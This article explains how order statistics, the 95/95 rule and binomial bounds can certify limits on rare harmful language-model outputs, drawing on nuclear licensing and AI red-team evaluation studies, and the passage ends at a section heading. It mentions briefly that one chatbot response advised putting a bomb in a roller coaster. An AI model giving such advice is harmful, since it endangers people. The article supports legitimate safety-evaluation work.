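# What order statistics can and cannot certify about rare harmful model outputs

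## Tolerance limits, the 95/95 rule and rare harmful outputs

An order statistic is a value with a given rank in a sorted sample, such as the largest or the second largest. Reactor engineers have used order statistics since the early 1990s to bound most of what a complex simulation can produce, and the same arithmetic works for a language model's outputs. In a small example, an evaluator draws 59 prompts at random from the requests users send to a chatbot and gives each one to the model once. A judge, either a person or another model, scores each response for harm from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The evaluator decided beforehand that scores up to 50 are acceptable. The highest score among the 59 responses is 31.

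The 59 scores are the sample. The population is all the pairs of prompt and response that could arise when these users write to this model at these settings. Some prompts are more likely than others, and the input distribution gives the probability of each. The 0.95 quantile of harm, also called the 95th percentile, is the score below which 95% of the population lies. The evaluator doesn't know this score, but the 95/95 rule bounds it using the largest score in the sample, which is 31. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of the population scores 31 or less.

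Statisticians call a number that does this job a tolerance limit. It comes with two percentages, which are easy to mix up because both happen to be 95 here. The content, written γ, is the share of the population that the limit is meant to cover. The confidence, written β, is how often the procedure gives a limit that really does cover that share, over many repeated samples. (The number 59 is the smallest n for which 1 − 0.95ⁿ reaches 0.95.)

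Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, illustrate the confidence figure with a simulation. They drew 1,000 samples of 58 values each from a distribution whose 95th percentile they knew to be 27.7, and used the largest value in each sample as the limit. (The exact solution for the sample size is about 58.4, which they round down and engineers in practice round up.) The limit was above 27.7 in 949 of the 1,000 samples. In the other 51 it was too low, and an analyst with only one of those samples would have had no sign of it. The limits ranged from 22.62 to 132.27. The 95% therefore describes how often the procedure gives a high enough limit, and the evaluator's particular limit of 31 either is high enough or isn't.

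Often the exact score matters less than whether a response is harmful, which here means scoring above 50. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a random prompt and response from the population is harmful. A tolerance limit on the score can also bound p. Glaeser (2010), in *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment*, explains for reactor limits that if the 95/95 tolerance limit is below the acceptance limit, at least 95% of results comply, with 95% confidence. Likewise, if the chatbot's tolerance limit is below 50, p is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. This bound is distribution-free, so it holds whatever the shape of the population's distribution. The draws must be random and independent, so that, once the population is fixed, the result of one draw gives no information about another.

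### Which prompt arrives, and which response

Pál and Makai treat the reactor simulation code as a black box and assume that a fixed input gives the same output on every run, to within computing accuracy. All the variation in the output therefore comes from the inputs, which the analyst draws at random because nobody knows their true values exactly.

A language model adds a second source of randomness. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each time, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. The same prompt can therefore give a harmless answer many times in a row and then a harmful one.

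*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) isolates this second source by studying the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. It computes upper and lower bounds on that probability because exact calculation is infeasible, as a vocabulary of |V| tokens and a response length of L give |V|ᴸ possible sequences. It also computes separate confidence intervals for the same prompt and model at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, because a model's failure rate depends on its settings, including temperature.

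The probability that one given prompt produces the harmful output is its elicitation probability. Write it q(x) for a prompt x, and write D(x) for the probability that x arrives. The failure rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities over the input distribution:

p = Σ D(x) q(x)

Very different models can have the same failure rate p. Suppose that one model gives a harmful response to any prompt 1% of the time, while another is harmless on 99% of the prompts that arrive and harmful every time on the remaining 1%. Both have a failure rate of 1%, and an evaluator who puts each randomly drawn prompt to the model once cannot tell them apart. The difference matters a lot to somebody who wants to cause harm, because they would have to keep asking the first model, but could get a harmful response from the second every time once they had found one bad prompt.

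To see the difference, an evaluator has to measure something else, such as the share of prompts that are risky. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes a method for verifying language models, counts a prompt as risky when the probability of a bad output exceeds a set threshold, and estimates that share for a prompt distribution. In a privacy test on 300 sampled prompts, the bad output was an address from the leaked Enron data and the threshold was 10%. For each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky, with 95% confidence. At that threshold, the uniformly leaky model above would have no risky prompts, while the other would have 1%.

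### Average, quantile and worst case

"How harmful is this model?" can refer to the average failure rate, a high quantile of harm, or the worst output the model could ever produce. People mix these up, and a tolerance limit gives information about only some of them.

The mean, a tolerance limit and the largest value in the same sample can be far apart, as a study of nuclear waste shows. In *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization*, Pérot, Le Cocguen and colleagues (2019) estimated how much hydrogen 2,714 waste drums were giving off at the French research centre of Cadarache. Measuring a single drum took more than a month, so they used a sample of 38. The mean was 2.18 litres a year. Their tolerance limit for the 90th percentile, at 90% confidence, was 8.3 litres a year, which was below the target threshold of 10, although the highest measurement in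 the sample was 13.97.

That is not a contradiction. The mean is the figure to use for the store's total output. The tolerance limit allows up to a tenth of the drums to exceed 8.3 litres, and a drum well over the threshold can be among them. The method gives no upper bound on the highest value among the unmeasured drums.

The same thing happens with harm scores. Imagine a Model A that gets a score of 15 on every response, and a Model B that gets a 1 on 99% of its responses and a 100 on the rest:

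| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm score | 15 | about 2 |
| 95th percentile of harm | 15 | 1 |
| Failure rate (score above 50) | 0 | 1% |
| Worst output | 15 | 100 |

Model B looks safer on the mean and much safer on the 95th percentile, but it is the only one of the two that ever does serious damage. An evaluator who reports only the 95th percentile will miss any harm that occurs in fewer than one response in twenty, however severe.

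A single catastrophic response in a random sample proves that the model can produce one, but no number of harmless responses rules out a worse one that was too improbable to appear. Pál and Makai similarly point out that a reactor system that is safe at the 95/95 level may still exceed its technological limit in rare events. They recommend stricter levels but concede that these require much more effort.

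### From Wilks to reactor licensing

Samuel Wilks published the method in 1941. Pál and Makai credit him with the first satisfactory way to set tolerance limits for a distribution known only to be continuous. Herbert Robbins later proved that only order statistics, which Wilks had used, can do this. In 1943 Abraham Wald extended the method to several variables, so an analyst could, for example, bound a temperature and a pressure jointly.

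Nuclear engineering adopted the method about fifty years later. A reactor's designers must show that in a postulated accident, such as a sudden loss of coolant, the calculated temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel stays under a regulatory limit, for example 1200 °C. They traditionally did this by using pessimistic assumptions in the calculation. According to Glaeser, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first proposed using uncertainty analysis in licensing in 1989. US rules let applicants use a realistic simulation if they also quantify its uncertainty, and NRC guidance sets the required probability of staying within the limits at 95% or more. Engineers now needed a 95% bound from simulations that took a lot of computation, and 59 runs were feasible. Pál and Makai describe 473 runs, the number for a two-sided limit with 99% content and 95% confidence, as hard to achieve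 in practice.

The German reactor-safety institute GRS introduced Wilks's formula to the field at the beginning of the 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017). Reactor vendors later adopted it, and the NRC licensed a method from AREVA in 2003 and one from Westinghouse, called ASTRUM, in 2004. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* reports that ASTRUM has since been used for large loss-of-coolant analyses at many operating plants.

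Order statistics seem to have become an accepted tool in several nuclear licensing systems, amid some argument over how to apply them, but never a universal one. Glaeser, who worked at GRS, wrote in 2010 that uncertainty analysis was becoming common practice worldwide, mainly on the basis of order statistics, but listed only four countries that had used them in licensing: the United States, Korea, Lithuania and Spain. In *Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty (BEPU)*, Ivanov, Bruna and colleagues (2019) explained why the broader approach of realistic simulation with quantified uncertainty was still not in wide use. They favour the approach, and write from IRSN, the French institute that advises the authorities on nuclear safety.

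### Why AI evaluators want the rule, and what it can certify

*Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, an article from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity in the nuclear industry to its simplicity and its good fit with existing regulation. Both qualities would appeal to anyone who has to test a language model and report the result to non-statisticians. A small team can read and score 59 responses by hand.

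An outside evaluator can also apply the rule without access to the model's weights or training data, just by sending prompts and reading the replies. The required sample size does not grow with the complexity of the input. Macián-Juan, Tietsch and Sassen (2012), in *Proposal for the Development and Implementation of an Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, note that in the GRS method the number of runs does not depend on how many uncertain parameters go into the simulation. This matters because prompts vary in wording, language, topic, length and intent, and no evaluator could test every combination.

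Tolerance limits based on order statistics also require no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is probably their most valuable feature for harm scores. There is no good reason to expect harm scores to follow a bell curve, since a well-behaved model might score near zero almost always and very high occasionally. In the waste-drum study, a log-normal distribution fitted to the 38 measurements gave a 95th percentile of 8.5 litres a year, but a statistical test rejected the fit, and Pérot and colleagues thought the figure would be difficult to justify to safety authorities. A language model's rare bad responses are in the tail, where the data support a fitted curve least.

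The drawback of this freedom is that the limits are loose. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, find that the 59-run limit tends to overshoot the true 95th percentile substantially. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) attributes the conservatism to discreteness. The analyst can choose only among the values in the sample, and so often has to take one more extreme than necessary. For a safety test, overestimating the 95th percentile errs on the side of caution. But the limit does not help with harms rarer than one in twenty, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that developers are deploying models to hundreds of millions of users. If 100 million people each sent one prompt, a 5% failure rate would mean five million harmful responses.

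A sample can certify something only in the sense of supporting a statement with a stated population, content and confidence. For the chatbot, the full statement is that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the responses this version of the model gives, at this temperature and to the requests these users send, score 31 or less with this judge. "The model passed a 95/95 safety test" leaves out the population, and readers will tend to assume a much broader one, such as every user and every use.

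A certificate in this sense can be bad news. One example is the finding, stated for a given population and confidence level, that at least 42% of a set of adversarial contexts are risky. A test with no failures also certifies something limited. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which covers tests in which evaluators deliberately try to provoke harmful output, treats such a result as evidence for an upper bound on the failure rate. It uses "false certification" for the case where a model with a non-zero failure rate produces no harmful outputs during the test by chance.

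## How the 59-sample rule is derived and what it states

The derivation needs only the multiplication rule for probabilities. Write Q for the γ quantile of the population. For the chatbot and a content of 95%, Q is the harm score that 95% of responses fall below. The evaluator doesn't know Q, but the definition of Q fixes how often a random response scores below it, and that is enough:

1. One random draw falls below Q with probability γ.
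2. If the draws are independent, all n of them fall below Q with probability γ × γ × … × γ = γⁿ.
3. The largest draw is below Q only if all the others are too, so it exceeds Q with probability 1 − γⁿ.

The probability in the last step is the confidence:

β = 1 − γⁿ

The confidence is just short of 95% with 58 draws (0.95⁵⁸ = 0.0510) and 95.15% with 59 (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485). The calculation doesn't use the score Q or anything else about the population.

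Pál and Makai (2013) give this proof in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis* and explain in words what β means, because they had seen engineers misinterpret it.

Raising the content takes many more samples than raising the confidence. With content at 95%, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the sample size from 59 to 90. With confidence at 95%, going from 95% to 99% content raises it to 299, and 99.9% content takes 2,995. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure of 2,995 for a detector of AI-written text, as the number of human-written documents the detector must process without a false alarm before an auditor can put its false-alarm rate below one in a thousand. At 95% confidence the sample size is roughly 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the content, so a harm ten times rarer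 needs about ten times as many samples.

### Limits from the second largest value and below

One freak response can set the largest value in a sample. An analyst who doesn't want to depend on it can take the second or third largest value as the limit, at the price of a bigger sample. The r-th largest value exceeds Q exactly when at least r of the n draws do. Each draw does so with probability 1 − γ, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and the confidence is

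β = 1 − Σ C(n, j) (1 − γ)ʲ γⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, r − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of n. For the largest value, r = 1, only the term j = 0 remains, and the formula shrinks to 1 − γⁿ.

Hallee and Metzroth, who worked at Idaho National Laboratory, list the sample sizes for the first five ranks and the average limit each produces when the population follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The true 95th percentile of that distribution is 1.645 and the 99th is 2.326.

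| Rank of the limit | Samples for 95/95 | Average limit (true value 1.645) | Samples for 99/95 | Average limit (true value 2.326) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 59 | 2.313 | 299 | 2.874 |
| 2nd largest | 93 | 2.115 | 473 | 2.716 |
| 3rd largest | 124 | 2.034 | 628 | 2.643 |
| 4th largest | 153 | 1.989 | 773 | 2.605 |
| 5th largest | 181 | 1.954 | 913 | 2.576 |

All five 95/95 designs have the same confidence, but larger samples give limits closer to the true 95th percentile. Most of this improvement comes from the first few increases in sample size. Hallee and Metzroth recommended using the fourth largest of 153 runs for their laboratory's own safety calculations because they expected diminishing returns from larger samples.

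The evaluator has to choose the rank before seeing the results. Suppose an evaluator scores 59 responses, decides that the worst one was a fluke, and reports the second largest score instead. The formula with n = 59 and r = 2 gives a confidence of 80%, so discarding that one response makes the limit four times as likely to be too low.

(Limits on several different measurements at once, such as toxicity and privacy leakage, also take more samples than a limit on one.)

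### Why the shape of the population drops out

A limit computed from a random sample covers a share of the population that varies from sample to sample, with a known distribution that is the same for every continuous population. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) gives a short proof. The proof replaces each score with the share of the population at or below it, so a score at the 80th percentile becomes 0.80. The new scores keep their original order and behave like random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The share of the population that the k-th smallest score covers is therefore the k-th smallest of n such numbers, which follows a Beta distribution (a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1) with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

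The share of the population at or below the largest of 59 scores follows a Beta(59, 1) distribution. On average the limit covers 59/60 of the population, or 98.3%, so it tends to overshoot the 95th percentile. It covers less than 95% in just under one sample in 20, and less than 90% in about one in 500, since 0.9⁵⁹ is about 0.002. When a 95/95 limit misses its target, it therefore seldom misses by much, at least as a share of the population.

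Before computers, analysts read such figures off charts. Murphy's *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (1948) provided charts for samples of up to 500. Analysts now solve the same equation numerically. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) solves it both for the sample size that a given content requires and for the content that an existing sample supports.

Simulations agree with the theory. *Mean-Tilted Intervals* (2026) reports tests of two-sided limits, which bound a population from below and above, on eight differently shaped distributions. At a target of 95% confidence, the limits built with Wilks's method covered the required share of the population in 95.3% to 100% of the samples.

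This derivation assumes a continuous population, in which no two scores are exactly equal. Harm scores usually include ties. A judge who grades from 0 to 4 will give many responses the same grade, and a chatbot that behaves well may get a 0 nearly every time. Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, modified the method so that it holds for any distribution. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, states that when there are ties, the limit covers at least as much of the population as the Beta distribution indicates, and sometimes more.

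Coarse scores make the rule more conservative. If a judge gives 90% of responses a 0 and the other 10% a 1, the correct 95% limit is 1. An evaluator with 59 samples will find that limit unless all 59 score 0, which happens one time in 500, so the real confidence is 99.8%. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that breaking ties at random would restore the exact confidence level, but a safety evaluator has little reason to do that.

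When scores tie, the guarantee covers responses that score *at or below* the limit, and "below the limit" can be badly wrong. For example, if every response in the population scores 20, the limit is 20 and no response scores below it.

### Zero failures in 59 tests

The coarsest score of all is a yes-or-no label, harmful or not. The evaluator now has no scores to rank and can only count failures. Suppose there are none. If the failure rate is p, the probability of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound on p is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

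(1 − p)⁵⁹ = 0.05, which gives p = 4.95%

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the general method, now called the Clopper–Pearson interval, for any number of failures in 1934. For zero failures it is the same calculation as the 95/95 rule, because the largest score is within the acceptable range exactly when no response fails. With 59 samples, an analyst using the 95/95 rule fixes the share of acceptable responses at 95% and gets a confidence of 95.15%, while one using Clopper–Pearson fixes the confidence at 95% and gets a share of 95.05%.

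A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so after n tests with no failures the bound is about 3/n. For 59 tests that is 5.08%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and calculates the exact bound for AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. If none of the 520 prompts produced a harmful response, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.57%, or about one in 174, assuming the tests are independent.

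Readers should check whether such a bound is one-sided, because a two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% error probability into 2.5% on each side. For 59 clean tests, the two-sided interval runs from zero to 6.1%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* also found a lower end of zero for a prompt that had produced no harmful samples. A clean run can limit how high the failure rate might be, but it can't show that the rate is above zero.

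Higher ranks also have a pass/fail version. Taking the second largest value as the limit corresponds to allowing one failure, so an evaluator can certify 95/95 with no failures in 59 tests, at most one in 93, two in 124, three in 153 or four in 181. A model with a failure rate of exactly 5% has a slightly less than 5% chance of passing any one of these. A model that fails 1% of the time easily meets the standard, but it has only a 55% chance of passing the 59-test version, compared with 96% for the 181-test version. A developer who is confident in a model should therefore prefer the longer test.

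The exact binomial formula is worth using here because a bell-curve approximation can overstate confidence. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, used such an approximation for a table of allowed failures, which accepts two failures in 110 runs as meeting 95/95. The exact formula gives a confidence of about 92% for that result, below the required 95%.

### What the 95% confidence refers to

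The confidence level describes how often the procedure produces a correct limit over repeated samples, not the probability that any one limit is correct. For pass/fail tests, a model with a failure rate of 5% or more has at most a 4.85% chance of passing all 59.

The share of passing models with a failure rate below 5% depends on which models came in for testing, and the 59 results contain no information about that. A model that passes therefore can't be said to have a 95% chance of meeting the standard, a misreading that Mandap and colleagues warn against for their own zero-event bound. If 1,000 models all have a failure rate of 6%, about 26 of them will get through 59 tests without a failure, because 0.94⁵⁹ is 0.026. The evaluator will report with 95% confidence that each of those 26 has a failure rate below 5%, and will be wrong every time. The procedure will still have worked as designed,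 since it passed far fewer than 50 of the 1,000.

To get a probability for this particular model, an evaluator needs a prior distribution, which states how plausible each failure rate was before the test. Pál and Makai's 2005 paper includes such a calculation. If the prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 59 clean tests give a 95.4% probability that the rate is below 5%. That is so close to the 95/95 figure that the misreading often does little harm. But probably nobody thinks a commercial chatbot is as likely to fail half the time as hardly ever, and a different prior gives a different answer.

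When the limit is the largest of 59 sampled values, the next response has a 98.3% chance of being within it. The next response is equally likely to take any of the 60 places in the ranking of all 60 responses, so it exceeds the other 59 with probability 1/60. Some people instead multiply the two 95% figures and conclude that the chance is 90%. Hulsman shows that the product, 90.25%, is a valid lower bound for tolerance limits in general, however the analyst constructs them, but it is much too pessimistic for the largest of 59 values. The 98.3% figure is an average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn. Proschan, in a paper for the US National Bureau of Standards, distinguishes statements about the average share covered from 95/95 statements, which are about how often the share reaches a target.

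A clean test also does not mean that the next one will be clean. A failure rate of 4.95% is consistent with the bound, and at that rate the next 59 responses would contain about three failures on average.

Pál and Makai raise what they call a serious objection, that the 95/95 pair is not unique. The largest of 59 values exceeds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, but it also exceeds the 98th with 70% confidence, and there are infinitely many other pairs. This seems to describe the Beta distribution more than a problem with the rule, since all the pairs are true together and lie on the same curve. But a report that omits the confidence can mislead, because the same 59 responses would support both "95% of responses are safe" and the better-sounding "98% of responses are safe". An evaluator can avoid this by fixing both numbers before testing.

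### Would a second sample give the same limit?

Pál and Makai mainly object that the limit, the largest of 59 values, is not repeatable. They hold that a safety analysis done twice should produce more or less the same limit. But two samples of 59 from the same population are equally likely to contain the larger maximum, so the second limit exceeds the first half the time. A regulator who repeats a company's analysis will therefore find a smaller safety margin in half of all cases, even if the company did everything right.

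A 2013 paper repeated its authors' earlier simulation with 59 values per sample instead of 58. The population was again log-normal (skewed, with a long upper tail). The first sample had a maximum of about 45, and 234 of the next 1,000 samples had a higher maximum.

The figure of 234 is consistent with the one-half rule, because the first sample happened to have a high maximum. Averaged over all possible first samples, half of the later maxima are higher. Pál and Makai prove that before the first sample is drawn, every count of higher maxima from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. Once the first maximum is fixed, the count will be close to a value that depends on it, which is about 233 for a maximum of 45. An analyst with only one sample can't work out that value, because they can't tell from the sample whether its maximum is high or low, and this makes the objection rather stronger.

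Such variation can change whether a sample passes. In the 2005 paper, Pál and Makai drew four samples of 100 values from this population and assumed a technological limit of 40. Three samples had maxima below 40 and would have passed, but the fourth had a maximum of 53 and would have failed. About 99% of the population is below 40, so the failure was a false alarm. With samples of 59, such a false alarm would happen about 40% of the time.

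M. A. Shockling ran a similar experiment on reactor results in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*. Shockling had an interest in the outcome because he worked for Westinghouse, a reactor vendor whose licensed method relies on the rule. He took about 2,725 peak cladding temperatures from simulated loss-of-coolant accidents at many plants and treated them as the whole population, so the true 95th percentile was known to be 1,771 °F. He then ran 10,000 mock analyses at each of three sample sizes, drawing results at random and using the one at the appropriate rank as the limit.

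| Sample size | Rank of the limit | Mean limit (°F) | Standard deviation (°F) | Share of limits above the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Largest | 1,921 | 101 | 94.9% |
| 124 | 3rd largest | 1,859 | 62 | 94.9% |
| 181 | 5th largest | 1,839 | 46 | 94.8% |

The last column hardly changes, and it matches the formula to within the noise of 10,000 trials. With more runs, the limits scatter less and are closer to the truth on average. The typical limit is 150 °F too high with 59 runs and about 70 °F too high with 181. Limits that are too low also miss by less in the larger samples. More runs do not always help, since in over 10% of the mock analyses the larger sample gave a higher limit than the 59 runs had. Shockling still argues that both sides should prefer larger samples, the regulator to avoid serious underestimates and the plant operator to avoid needless restrictions.

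Shockling worked for Westinghouse, which is a reason to be careful about what we conclude from the experiment. It can't show that Westinghouse's simulations match real reactors, because it treats their output as the truth. But the part that matters here is arithmetic, which anyone can check against the binomial formula. Hallee and Metzroth, who didn't work for a vendor, also found that the choice of rank has the most effect on how repeatable the results are.

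The objection does not refute the rule. Pál and Makai found about 940 limits in 1,000 above the true percentile, within the range of 938 to 964 that they calculated from the formula, and they accept that the behaviour they describe follows from the randomness of the maximum. The rule guarantees how often the limit will be high enough, but not that two limits will agree.

The limits also vary much more in score than in the share of the population they cover. The lowest of the 1,000 limits, at 22, still covered about 88% of the population, while the highest, at 132, covered practically all of it. When a population has a long upper tail, a small difference in the share covered can mean a very large difference in score.

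Pál and Makai's proposed replacement, the sign test, doesn't remove the variation either. It counts how many results are within the acceptance limit and puts a confidence bound on the proportion, as Clopper–Pearson does. With 59 runs and no violations allowed, it passes and fails exactly the same samples as the 95/95 rule. Its advantages are that it extends easily to several outputs and doesn't lead people to treat the largest value as a fixed property of the system.

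That temptation is probably the part of the objection that matters most for language models. Suppose a developer reports a highest harm score of 31 for one version of a chatbot and 44 for the next, each from 59 responses. If nothing had changed between the versions, the second score would still be higher half the time. Each score is a valid 95/95 limit for its own version, but the difference between them is very weak evidence that the newer version is more harmful.

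## Risk bounds for language models from random test samples

Developers usually want a bound so they can decide, for example, whether to release a model or where to set a filter. If they draw test cases at random from the traffic they care about, order statistics and the matching pass/fail tests can support such decisions with a stated confidence.

### Concluding that a dangerous capability is absent

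Evaluators can readily show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as writing a working cyberattack, but *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) finds that they rarely provide rigorous evidence that a model lacks one. The paper treats absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator picks a threshold p₀, the lowest success rate that would be unacceptable, and assumes that the model's true rate p is at least p₀. After n independent trials with k successes, the evaluator rejects this assumption only if a model with success rate p₀ would have k or fewer successes at most 5% of the time. "Absent" therefore means that the success rate is below p₀, though it could still be above zero.

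For a threshold of 1%, the sample sizes are those for 99% content and 95% confidence, starting with no successes in 299 trials. What the evaluator also needs to know is the power, which is the probability that the test clears a model whose true rate really is below the threshold. The binomial formula gives these figures:

| Successes allowed | Trials | Power if the true rate is 0.1% | Power if the true rate is 0.5% |
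|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 4 | 913 | 99.8% | 52% |

Almost four out of five models whose rate is half the threshold fail the shortest test. A failed test is therefore often inconclusive. An evaluator who expects a rate near the threshold needs thousands of trials or a different threshold.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* found a similar problem in the eight public test suites it examined. Seven have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% threshold, but the largest has only 2,100 of the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model that fails on one in a thousand prompts would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in one suite, StrongREJECT.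 Comparing two models takes even more data. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

These calculations only work if n counts independent trials, and developers often count something else. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how developers report zero or near-zero results. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a Gemini report counted challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each, depending on complexity. None of these numbers can be used directly as n. A reported 0% with no denominator doesn't support any bound.

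### Stopping early, and testing several capabilities

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in the 1940s, lets an evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It compares the threshold p₀ with a specific lower rate p₁. After each trial the evaluator updates a running score, the log-likelihood ratio, which is higher the better p₁ explains the results compared with p₀:

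L = k ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − k) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Each failed attempt by the model raises L slightly and each success lowers it a lot. If the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, the test clears the model when L reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and stops without clearing it when L falls to −2.94.

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives a formula for how soon a run with no successes can stop. With p₀ at 1% and p₁ at 0.1%, it can stop after 326 trials. A run with one success can stop at trial 581. Testing a model with a true rate of 0.1% takes about 410 trials on average, roughly a third fewer than the 628 needed for a fixed test with about the same power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that tests need up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

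The sequential test can tolerate one stray success without committing the evaluator to 628 trials from the start, but it needs at least as many trials as the 299-trial test for a model that never succeeds. The saving also depends on the alternative rate, p₁. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which discusses the same test for automated driving, considers the usual way of deriving p₁ arbitrary and finds that p₁ has a large effect on the amount of testing. If p₁ is 0.5% instead of 0.1%, a run with no successes has to last 585 trials.

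An evaluator can't get the same saving by checking an ordinary fixed test as the results come in. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), 100 unadjusted looks at accumulating data raised the false-positive rate from about 5% to 37.6%. (Anytime-valid tests allow unlimited looks, at some cost in power.)

Testing many capabilities creates a similar problem. If a model were at the 1% threshold on ten unrelated capabilities, an evaluator who ran 299 trials of each would wrongly clear at least one of them 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error probability among the ten tests, which raises the requirement to 528 trials without a success for each capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide the Simes correction, which is less strict. An evaluator needs no correction to claim only that all ten rates are below the threshold, provided they make that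 claim only when all ten tests pass, because a model over the threshold on any capability has at most a 5% chance of passing that capability's test.

### Choosing a system prompt

A developer often has several versions of a product to choose from, such as a chatbot with different system prompts (the standing instructions it receives before each user's message). The version with the best average result on test data can still do badly in its worst cases. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that first eliminates the prompts whose risk might be too high.

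The developer supplies the candidate prompts, a random sample of user queries, and a loss function that scores each response, with higher scores worse. The developer also picks a risk measure, such as the 92.5th percentile of toxicity, a limit on it, and a confidence level. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on every query with every candidate prompt, and score the responses.
2. For each prompt, compute an upper confidence bound on the risk measure.
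3. Keep the prompts whose bound is below the limit.
4. Among those, pick the best by some other standard, such as helpfulness. The same data can serve for this.

With 95% confidence, every prompt that passes the third step has a true risk within the limit, so the developer can choose freely among them afterwards. This guarantee requires correcting for the number of prompts tested, again by dividing up the error probability. Sometimes no prompt passes, in which case Zollo and colleagues suggest that the organisation may have to improve the model before deploying it.

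The 95/95 rule bounds one quantile, whereas the second step here uses a technique from 2022 that bounds all of them at once. The distribution function F(s) is the share of responses that score s or less. If 3,400 out of 3,500 sampled responses score 0.2 or less, the sample's estimate of F(0.2) is 97.1%. Subtracting a suitable margin from the estimate at every score gives a lower curve, and with 95% confidence the true F is above this curve everywhere. The simplest margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality and is the same at every score:

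margin = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

For 3,500 responses, the margin is 2.3 percentage points. To bound the 92.5th percentile, the developer uses the score that 94.8% of the sample doesn't exceed, because subtracting the margin leaves at least 92.5% of the population at or below it. An order statistic chosen for this one quantile could be lower, at about the 93.3% point of the sample, because it doesn't have to bound the whole curve.

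In return, the developer can bound many other risk measures with no further loss of confidence. One is the average score of the worst tenth of responses, known in finance as conditional value at risk. Unlike a percentile, it reflects how bad the worst responses are. It equals the average of all the quantiles from the 90th percentile up, so averaging the upper bounds on those quantiles gives an upper bound on it.

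The DKW margin is a poor choice for this, however. The lower curve stops at 97.7%, so the developer has to assume the worst possible score for the top 2.3% of the population. On a scale from 0 to 1, this makes the bound for the worst tenth at least 0.23, even if every sampled response scores 0. Zollo and colleagues also use Berk–Jones bounds, which are tighter in the tails. These bounds use the Beta distributions of the order statistics, under which very little of the population is likely to score above the highest values in a large sample.

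The main experiment used 20 system prompts and 3,500 queries from a public Anthropic dataset for training helpful and harmless chatbots. The chatbot was Flan-T5-XXL, which has 11.3 billion parameters, and the losses were toxicity scores from the Detoxify classifier. Zollo and colleagues required the 92.5th percentile of toxicity to be at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. On held-out data, the prompt with the best average helpfulness violated this limit, while the prompt that the method selected stayed within it. With the more helpful prompt, the response at the 92.5th percentile advised putting a bomb in a roller coaster. With the selected prompt, the model refused to answer the same question.

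The limit leaves the most toxic 7.5% of responses unbounded, and Zollo and colleagues suggest bounding more extreme quantiles in future work. Still, the experiment shows that considering a high quantile can reverse a choice based on averages, and a developer who already scores the responses can do this with little extra work.

### Setting a filter threshold from 299 conversations

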